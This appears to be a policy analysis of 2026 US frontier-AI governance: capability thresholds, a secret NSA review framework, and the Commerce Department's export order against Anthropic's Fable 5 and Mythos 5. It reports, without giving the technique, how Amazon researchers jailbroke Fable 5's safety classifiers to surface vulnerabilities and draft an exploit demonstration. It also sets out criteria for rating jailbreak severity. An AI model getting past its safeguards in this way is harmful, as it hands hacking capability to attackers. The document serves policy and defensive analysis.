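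To check whether a parameter threshold tracks hacking ability, an official can give the same hacking test to models on both sides of it. If several small models beat several large ones, the threshold needs to change. Other warning signs would be a run of new models at 1.9 trillion parameters, just under the threshold, or a licensing office that approves nearly every application.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of judging individual models. This works well for deciding which companies' security to inspect, and a company can't escape regulation by scaling back one model. It is less helpful for exports, because the same developer sells both harmless and dangerous models, which officials must still tell apart.

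### Drawing the line by tested capability

The United States moved to testing with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

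The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered, and if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days. The company and the government then jointly choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order sets that period at up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to *other trusted partners*, though press reports usually describe it as the 30 days before a model's release. If the partners then have exclusive access for a month, the public could wait two months or more.

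The signed order was milder than an earlier draft, which had a mandatory 90-day review. Trump called off a signing ceremony for that draft on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead, The Next Web reported. Companies had wanted a review of only 14 days, according to NDTV, and the final length was a compromise.

The real threshold is secret, but if the NSA covered any model that can exploit 30 of the 50 flawed programs, Heron would be covered, even though it is unrestricted under the Chinese numbers. Coverage alone would not make it illegal to sell Heron to foreigners, because the order has no export provision and its section on frontier models specifically does not authorise mandatory licensing. But the order leaves every agency's existing legal authority intact, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

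### The framework nobody published

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline, a White House official confirmed to Axios. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with those companies, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The administration did not publish the framework, and in September more than 25 organisations from left and right asked for its release, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Lawfare published Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026).

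What is known of its contents comes mainly from people briefed at the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They described these terms:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are outside it, and nothing in it restricts them once their developers have released them.
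- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, few employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

The reported definition differs slightly from the one in the order. "National security risks" could include biology, whereas the order's tests cover only cyber capability. "State of the art" is also relative, so Heron might stop being covered when a stronger model appeared, even though it would be just as good at hacking. The downloadable rival that exploits 38 programs would easily exceed the assumed threshold but escape review.

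For exports, the most important missing detail is who counts as a trusted partner. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. An allied government therefore can't tell whether it will get a covered model when the first partners do, when the public does, or not at all.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune. If the test questions were public, developers could train their models to fail them, and an adversary could learn which attacks the NSA considers most dangerous. These are respectable reasons to hide the questions, but they do not justify hiding the deadlines, the appeal procedure or the conditions for becoming a trusted partner.

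### Is the review really voluntary?

A company can formally ignore the framework. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden note that the order sets no penalty for this but warn that a company that stays out may do worse in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. The classified test gives companies another reason to take part, because a developer can find out whether its model is covered only by participating, according to *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

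Critics go further and call it licensing, including the Foundation for American Innovation on the right, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress on the left, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Their best evidence is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

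OpenAI received no public order, and the wait was shorter than the 30 days in the framework. But it delayed its main product at an official's request and released it after getting permission, as if it needed a licence. It may have been concerned about security, or it may have feared retaliation. Because the system is informal, outsiders can't tell which, and a foreign customer waiting for the model can't appeal in either case.

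A capability test can also give the wrong result. Testers may use clumsy prompts or give the model too little time, and miss abilities that a patient attacker later finds. They may test for hacking when the danger is that the model could help someone make a pathogen. Or the benchmark may be so old that every new model passes. An official should doubt the result if a model that failed the test is used in serious attacks, or if outside experts rank the models very differently from the NSA.

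Outside experts can't do that comparison if they never see the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, so nobody independent can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors because they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, while cleared agencies would keep the final decision. This would take longer, but it would let officials find an error before an attacker did.

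### Drawing the line by added risk

Both rules so far look at the model alone. A third approach compares it with what an attacker could already use. Anthropic proposed a version of this on 30 June, while explaining why the government had lifted its controls. The company's four criteria rate a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
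2. **Breadth:** how many different attacking tasks it works for
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how much skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack
4. **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique

The June controls stemmed from a report that Amazon researchers had used a jailbreak to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic repeated the work, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. By this comparison, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but other laboratories can run the same check.

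Suppose someone jailbreaks Heron with a single prompt that works on every kind of hacking task and is already on a public forum. The jailbreak scores high on breadth, ease and discoverability but low on capability gain, since Heron exploits 40 programs and the free alternative exploits 38. Anthropic's June proposal has no formula for combining the scores, so one official could call this an emergency while another calls it trivial. The criteria make most sense if capability gain comes first, because the ease of a jailbreak hardly matters when it adds nothing to what attackers already have.

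The same comparison can apply to a whole model, although Anthropic did not propose it for that. The official should then test the model in the form the buyer would receive. A buyer who gets Heron's weights can strip out the safeguards, so the relevant score is 40. For a buyer of hosted access, the safeguards stay in place and the score might be only 5, though a jailbreak could raise it. Training computation can't capture this difference, since it is identical for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model underneath.

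The table compares the answers for Heron, for Heron if it had no strong free rival, and for Ox, an imaginary translation model with 2.5 trillion weights.

| Model | Size, by the Chinese thresholds | Tested capability, if the threshold is 30 of 50 | Added risk if the weights are sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron: exploits 40; best free model exploits 38 | Free | Covered | Small |
| Heron: exploits 40; best free model exploits 10 | Free | Covered | Large |
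| Ox: exploits 3; best free model exploits 38 | Controlled | Not covered | None |

Added risk is the most useful of the three measures for an export decision, because it is the only one that shows whether refusing a sale would deprive an attacker of anything. It is also the easiest to get wrong. Even two extra exploits can be a serious risk if one of them opens a payment system that every bank uses. The result also depends on which models are used for comparison. Anthropic's comparison included hosted models from OpenAI, which an attacker can lose access to. A downloadable rival is a much stronger reason to allow a sale, because an attacker who has downloaded it can keep using it.

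An official who compares each new model only with its current rivals can also miss a gradual rise in capability. If each new model exploits two more programs than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the models available to everyone exploit twenty more. The Diffusion Rule had a similar weakness, since its threshold rose with the best open model. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that existing models are already capable enough to be useful to attackers, so a model that adds only a little to the present level is not necessarily safe. Officials can notice the drift by also measuring every new model against a fixed baseline, such as the best models available on 1 January 2026.

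A sensible procedure would use all three measures in turn. Officials can use size, which is easy to measure, to choose which models to test first, provided that they also sample smaller ones. The test can then identify models that deserve a closer look, and comparing those with free alternatives can show whether a restriction would do any good. If free alternatives can do the same things, officials may still need to warn hospitals and banks, but keeping the model from foreigners would mostly hurt its customers.

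### Is securitisation bound to come?

All this assumes that officials will judge each model on its merits. Some writers expect the state to take control of models as they become more powerful, whatever the tests show. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a hedge fund. Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026) mentions a podcast in which he suggested that governments would inevitably seek to control AI as it advanced.

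Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, took the opposite view in his March 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*. He wrote that AI's move into national security was not a foregone conclusion, although people often portrayed it as one, and that they should not treat it that way.

A prediction that the government will take over AI could help bring that about. A laboratory that expects a takeover has good reason to hire former officials and describe its product as a strategic weapon. Officials then hear from the best-informed people in the industry that AI falls under their authority. Supporters of ordinary commercial rules expect to lose and put their effort elsewhere. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) examines this kind of talk in 25 speeches and other statements about AI in the United States. Such evidence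 can show how people argued for control, but not whether control would have come without those arguments.

By August 2026 Leicht had largely changed his mind. In *Locked Down* he calls his position "optimistic fatalism" and says outright that securitisation will happen. He argues that states have absorbed dangerous technologies before, and that AI is easier to absorb than most because it depends on a few companies, huge data centres and government goodwill. He thinks companies can offer only probable and temporary answers to questions about jailbreaks or stolen weights, which will never satisfy intelligence officials. He also expects the government to get used to controlling releases through the review window. Once the NSA sees every important model first, it can delay a release by taking longer over its tests.

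The evidence since then partly supports Leicht. In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models. The December discoveries gave the agencies a much better reason for concern than the Amazon report had. But officials have also retreated. The mandatory review became voluntary on paper, the June controls ended after 18 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public. Leicht argues that officials overreach, partly back down and keep some of what they gained each time. This fits 2026 well enough, but two or three cases in one year are too few to establish a ratchet.

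Much of the disagreement goes away if the prediction separates inspecting a model from withholding it. Governments were probably always going to want to inspect a model that can break into banks, and forecasts had little to do with that. It is still undecided whether they will then withhold the model from allies, and whether they will use a published procedure or a secret one. Leicht's earlier warning still holds, because an official who thinks a lockdown is coming regardless has little reason to write careful criteria for avoiding it.

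His later essay recommends acting as though the details can change. He wants Congress to pass a modest law before the next crisis, civilian agencies to keep a role, and independent evaluators to become better than the NSA at testing models. If outsiders could measure Heron as well as the intelligence agencies can, officials would find it much harder to argue that the whole decision must be secret.

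## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, step by step

The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on 12 June 2026, ten days into the 60 that officials had to build classified tests for frontier models. Officials had no agreed threshold for a dangerous model or scale for rating the danger of a jailbreak. They made the decision in about a day, largely by telephone. Most of what outsiders know about the calls comes from people on either side who spoke to reporters anonymously.

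### The quarrel over the customer list

Officials were already unhappy about who had Mythos. Project Glasswing began with 12 American launch partners and then added about 40 more US software companies, according to Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction for Fortune, *The week that changed AI* (2026). Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 more organisations to receive access, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

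A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly withdrew that customer's access once the government asked. But the White House says the episode led it to first threaten export controls, a couple of weeks before it used them, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. So some officials were already considering emergency controls before they heard about any jailbreak.

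### 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to a small group. It had limited Mythos Preview to vetted partners, but decided that strong safeguards made a public version of the new model acceptable.

The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" meant that a user who got slightly past the classifiers would normally reach only routine security work, not the dangerous abilities. The company also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, although it knew some customers would dislike this.

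Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks existed for every safeguard in the industry and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

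Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, but a source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. No rule required approval at the time. An administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. The complaint is accurate, but by Anthropic's account it would apply equally to any other developer.

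### 11 June: Amazon's report reaches the White House

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to prompt it to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Bessent had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because he worried about cyberattacks on banks.

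Reports differ on how the subject came up. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy was on a scheduled call about something else. Cai and Haslett were told that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback, according to their Politico report, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

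Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but the administration acted only against Anthropic.

### 12 June: a request, or an ultimatum

By Friday morning Bessent was discussing the model with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Politico. They decided to ask Anthropic to take the model down first, instead of asking for a fix while it stayed available or waiting for the government's own testers to measure how serious the bypass was.

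The two sides describe the calls that followed differently. A senior White House official said that export controls were a last resort after officials had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to work with them. A person close to the company said there was no begging or asking, only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat. Axios reports that the call that set this deadline took place at 1 p.m.

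Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. Cai and Haslett report that he argued the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source close to the company says Anthropic never refused to resolve the problem. Both accounts can be accurate if officials were asking for an immediate withdrawal and Amodei was offering to investigate.

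President Trump then directed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick phoned Amodei to warn him that a letter was coming, and Anthropic received it at 5.21 p.m.

Under the letter, Anthropic needed an individual licence to send either model to any other country or give any foreign person access to it, even inside the United States. The requirement would last until further notice. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which quotes from a copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

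Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported from another copy of the letter that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The two reports can be reconciled, because Lutnick named the kind of user the law is concerned with but apparently gave no evidence about what such a user could do with Fable 5. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. Lawyers also dispute whether the powers he cited extend to hosted access.

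### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

The order's terms would have let American citizens in the United States keep using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were citizens.

A provider of hosted models usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these proves citizenship. Blocking every connection from abroad would have cut off travelling Americans and still let in a French student in Boston, who is a foreign person under the export rules. Business customers are even harder to check, because one company's account may carry requests from thousands of employees the provider has never dealt with. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls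 on users' nationality.

Anthropic might have built a passport check with enough time, but the order took effect at once. The company could apply for licences but would have had to block foreigners from both models while it waited. Because mistakes carried criminal penalties, the only quick way to comply was to switch off both models for every customer, which Anthropic did by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

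Lutnick seems to have intended the shutdown. A US official told Axios that Amodei called back after reading the letter because he realised the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the administration deliberately used a rule about foreigners to take the models away from Americans as well.

### The administration's account of the risk

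David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public defence of the order the next day on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had bypassed the barriers separating the consumer model from the hacking abilities of Mythos. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks describing the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accusing Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls "reluctantly" when he declined.

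The argument has some force. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and only safeguards kept Fable 5 from offering the same abilities. If those safeguards had a flaw, officials could reasonably want the model offline until someone had determined how serious it was. White House officials were also baffled that Amodei, who they said had compared the dangers of his technology to a nuclear bomb, would not pause the model over a known flaw.

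Officials gave other reasons too, and they don't all call for the same response. One official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. A better classifier would not have met that concern. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the order stemmed partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, which is a reason to check the customer list.

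The suspicion about China is also a much better explanation than the jailbreak for why the order covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5's users already had a version with fewer safeguards, so they had no need to jailbreak Fable 5.

### Anthropic's account and its check

Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood an ordinary result. It said in its 12 June statement that the technique had exposed a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. A company source later told Reuters that developers had already patched them. Anthropic said that if the government recalled every company's models over findings like this, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

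Anthropic later tested weaker models, both its own and rivals', and they reproduced Amazon's findings. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities and were among the eight models that could also write the demonstration exploit.

This is strong evidence about the results in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show how well the same technique might have worked on harder targets. A better test would apply the technique to tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique unlocked just one borderline behaviour and exposed no ability unique to Mythos. A US official told Axios that the government also ran tests, but described no results that contradict Anthropic's account.

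Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report when Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter on 14 June supporting the company's position.

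Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, also opposed the controls. He told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. The demonstration supports Anthropic's claim that withdrawing Fable 5 would not stop attackers, but it also raises doubts about the safeguards on the models that stayed online.

### What CAISI concluded

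The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the original and revised safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

A US official told Axios that Anthropic came to Washington hoping to show that it had already resolved everything, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes insufficient. This doesn't contradict what Anthropic reports, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still need a repair in one place.

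The public learned of the favourable verdict through the company that benefits from it. But if the verdict is accurate, it is awkward for the administration, because it covers the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick sent his letter. Officials could still say they had to act before CAISI had finished, though that would justify a pause of a few days better than one of more than two weeks.

### From impasse to partial relief

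Anthropic's technical staff had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a result. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. On Thursday 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides might resolve the dispute by working together on a method for judging when a jailbreak was serious.

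Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who could discuss the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists, took a larger part as the talks grew more technical. People told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Fortune (2026), that Amodei took a "hands-off role" and that this reduced friction, but another source told Axios that he never stepped aside. The Treasury, the NSA, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office joined the technical discussions, and the heads of various agencies had to approve the changes.

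Lutnick wrote to Brown on Friday 26 June that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the approved list had more than 100 US institutions. These institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. This permission did not cover Fable 5.

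The model with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using it, since they could vet 100 institutions but not the general public. It also shows that they would accept use by foreign nationals who worked for a trusted American employer. If the order had set those terms on 12 June, the largest American users would not have gone two weeks without Mythos 5.

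Lutnick kept the right to change the scope of the controls and could alter the approved list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### 30 June: the settlement and its price

Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day. It was to return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms afterward.

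| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, in the US and abroad | A small group of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | The public again | Approved US organisations, with others still waiting |

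Anthropic did not restore access to Mythos 5 for all its former users, even though no export control prevented it from doing so. The company said it was still coordinating with the government before expanding access to other American and foreign partners.

Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell whether an ordinary programmer is interrupted once a month or several times a day. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, its customers are putting up with these interruptions for very little extra security.

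Anthropic also made four public commitments:

- **Early access:** Government testers will get models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release.
- **Information:** The company will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let officials test the safeguards it builds in response.
- **Research:** It will provide staff, dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint work with the government.
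- **Common standards:** It will help to develop a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, but Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded part of it as commitments. Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to reconsider "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

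A disagreement about whether Anthropic is cooperating properly could bring back the licence requirement. The quoted terms don't define adequate cooperation or set an end date.

### What the shutdown did to users, staff and defenders

The direct harm to ordinary customers was probably modest. Few can have built much on a three-day-old model, and they could go back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is not a count of how many had used it by 12 June. Customers also learned that the government could remove a model within hours of telling its developer, which matters more to a hospital or a bank than losing a new product for 18 days.

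The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, many of whom needed the models for their work. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers best able to fix the problem that worried the government. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted these employees, but only for Mythos 5. The exemption suggests that officials came to agree, although they haven't said so. For the next four days, on paper, a French researcher at Anthropic could use Mythos 5, the less protected model, without a licence but needed one for the public model, Fable 5.

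Defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and those not on the approved list waited longer. *Cyber leaders urge US to lift curbs on Anthropic's security models* (Kachwala) reports that security leaders at companies including Nvidia and Adobe argued that the ban hampered efforts to stop digital attacks. Their argument is plausible, since Glasswing was meant to find flaws before attackers do. But nobody has published a count of the flaws that stayed unpatched longer because of the shutdown, or of the attacks it prevented.

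The order also worried investors. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank calls it "not great news for U.S. tech firms" if it proves more than temporary. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to go public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observes that the risk of officials switching off the company's models again could create uncertainty for the offering. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to settle, whatever it thought of the order.

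### The model or the company?

The Trump administration had been fighting Anthropic for months before anyone jailbroke Fable 5. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and on 3 March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never given an American business. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump called the company's staff "leftwing nut jobs".

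Sacks and a White House official said that the export controls had nothing to do with that dispute. Some evidence supports their account. Axios's *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) describes an April meeting at which two of the officials later involved in the June decision tried to repair relations. Amazon, which raised the alarm, also had a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

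Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. Officials also talked about the company's attitude almost as much as its software, which is odd if their concern was a cyber weapon. One complained to Axios that "they screwed us", and a person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that "an attitude fix" might be enough if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak.

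After the order, an administration official said that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, and that any model that did would have to go through the government. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that the policy was not only about punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI agreed to the request and never received a public order. The administration may therefore have been harsher on Anthropic because it disliked the company, because Amodei would not withdraw the model when asked, or because Fable 5 was already in public use.

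One case can't separate these explanations. It does show that the Commerce Department can get a hosted model taken offline worldwide in about five hours, and that a nationality rule excludes everyone when the provider can't check nationality. It shows much less about how officials would treat the next model. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) points out that Commerce and Anthropic negotiated the resolution in private. Other developers therefore can't tell what evidence triggered the controls or what standard Anthropic had to meet to end them. It would be a much better test if someone found an equally narrow jailbreak in a released model of similar strength from a company on good terms with the White House, and the company's chief executive also asked for more time.

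## Choosing the legal power to restrict a model

Congress has never passed a law about foreigners' use of hosted AI models, so an official who wants to stop it has to use a power meant for something else. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used two such powers in June 2026, and lawyers still dispute whether either applies. The choice of power also determines how quickly a control takes effect and who gets a hearing before it does.

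The table compares six routes. Its entries on hosted access and outputs are judgements about unsettled law, because no court appears to have ruled on either.

| Power | Weights | Hosted access | Outputs | Speed | Process owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control-list entry | Yes | Doubtful | Only if the entry describes them | Months to write, days to take effect | A published rule, though comments may come afterwards |
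| "Is informed" letter | Yes, if the risk named in the regulation exists | Disputed | Arguable | Hours | Notice to the company; no sign-off from other departments, according to BIS |
| Interim control on emerging technology | Yes | Disputed | Arguable | Potentially as fast as a letter | Interagency review and public notice, according to House members |
| Emergency economic powers | Probably | Possibly, as a service | Weak, because of an exemption for informational materials | Fast once an emergency is in force | A presidential declaration of emergency |
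| Voluntary agreement | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Days or weeks | None |
| New statute | If Congress chooses | If Congress chooses | If Congress chooses | Slow to pass, possibly quick to use | Whatever Congress requires |

A control-list entry is the most conventional route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote one for model weights in the Diffusion Rule, but has since deleted it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests 0Y521, a holding category on the list that BIS could use once officials know which technical features worry them. Every developer could then see the same threshold. A public rule can also take effect quickly. The November 2026 chip rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment. Deciding what to write takes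 much longer. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, but took 18 months to publish the rule that did so.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most US sanctions, is better suited to restricting services than export law is, and the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. But the Harvard Law Review essay considers this route even shakier than the one Lutnick took. The Berman Amendment bars the government from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", which arguably include a model and its answers. The existing emergency over information technology, declared in Executive Order 13873, was meant for imports from foreign adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. A president could declare a new emergency aimed at exports, but the Berman Amendment would still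 apply.

A voluntary agreement needs no legal basis beyond the developer's consent, but developers negotiate knowing that the government may have stronger options. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He was referring to companies that don't follow the path in the June executive order. A developer deciding whether to cooperate therefore has to estimate whether those tools would survive in court.

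### The two provisions behind the June letter

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited a regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), and a statute, 50 USC 4817(b)(1).

The regulation lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports, re-exports or transfers of any item subject to the export regulations. BIS can do so when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with a "military-intelligence" user, or in a military-intelligence use, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

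Commerce has a reasonable case that the models pose a risk. Foreign intelligence services would clearly like a model that finds and exploits software flaws, and Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give Commerce's finding some factual basis. But Lutnick weakened the case by not explaining which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, an omission the Harvard Law Review essay points out.

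The order's breadth is much harder to defend, because the regulation concerns a short list of countries while the letter covered every foreign person. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has used "is informed" letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Neither Just Security nor Mayer Brown knows of a precedent for one this broad.

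Commerce could reply that a control on Chinese addresses alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Paris. This is a decent argument for restricting users whom Anthropic can't identify, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic needed a licence for its own foreign researchers, whose identities it knew. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted those researchers from the Mythos 5 control.

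The statute fits the breadth of the restriction better. It lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and neither legal analysis mentions a list of countries. But the same section seems to require an interagency and public-notice process before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed that process for the models.

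Kessler testified in July that the June control had no interagency review and needed none, because BIS doesn't necessarily send "is informed" letters to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, as it does with licence applications. That reasoning may be sound under 744.22, but it is weaker under 4817 if the members have read that section correctly.

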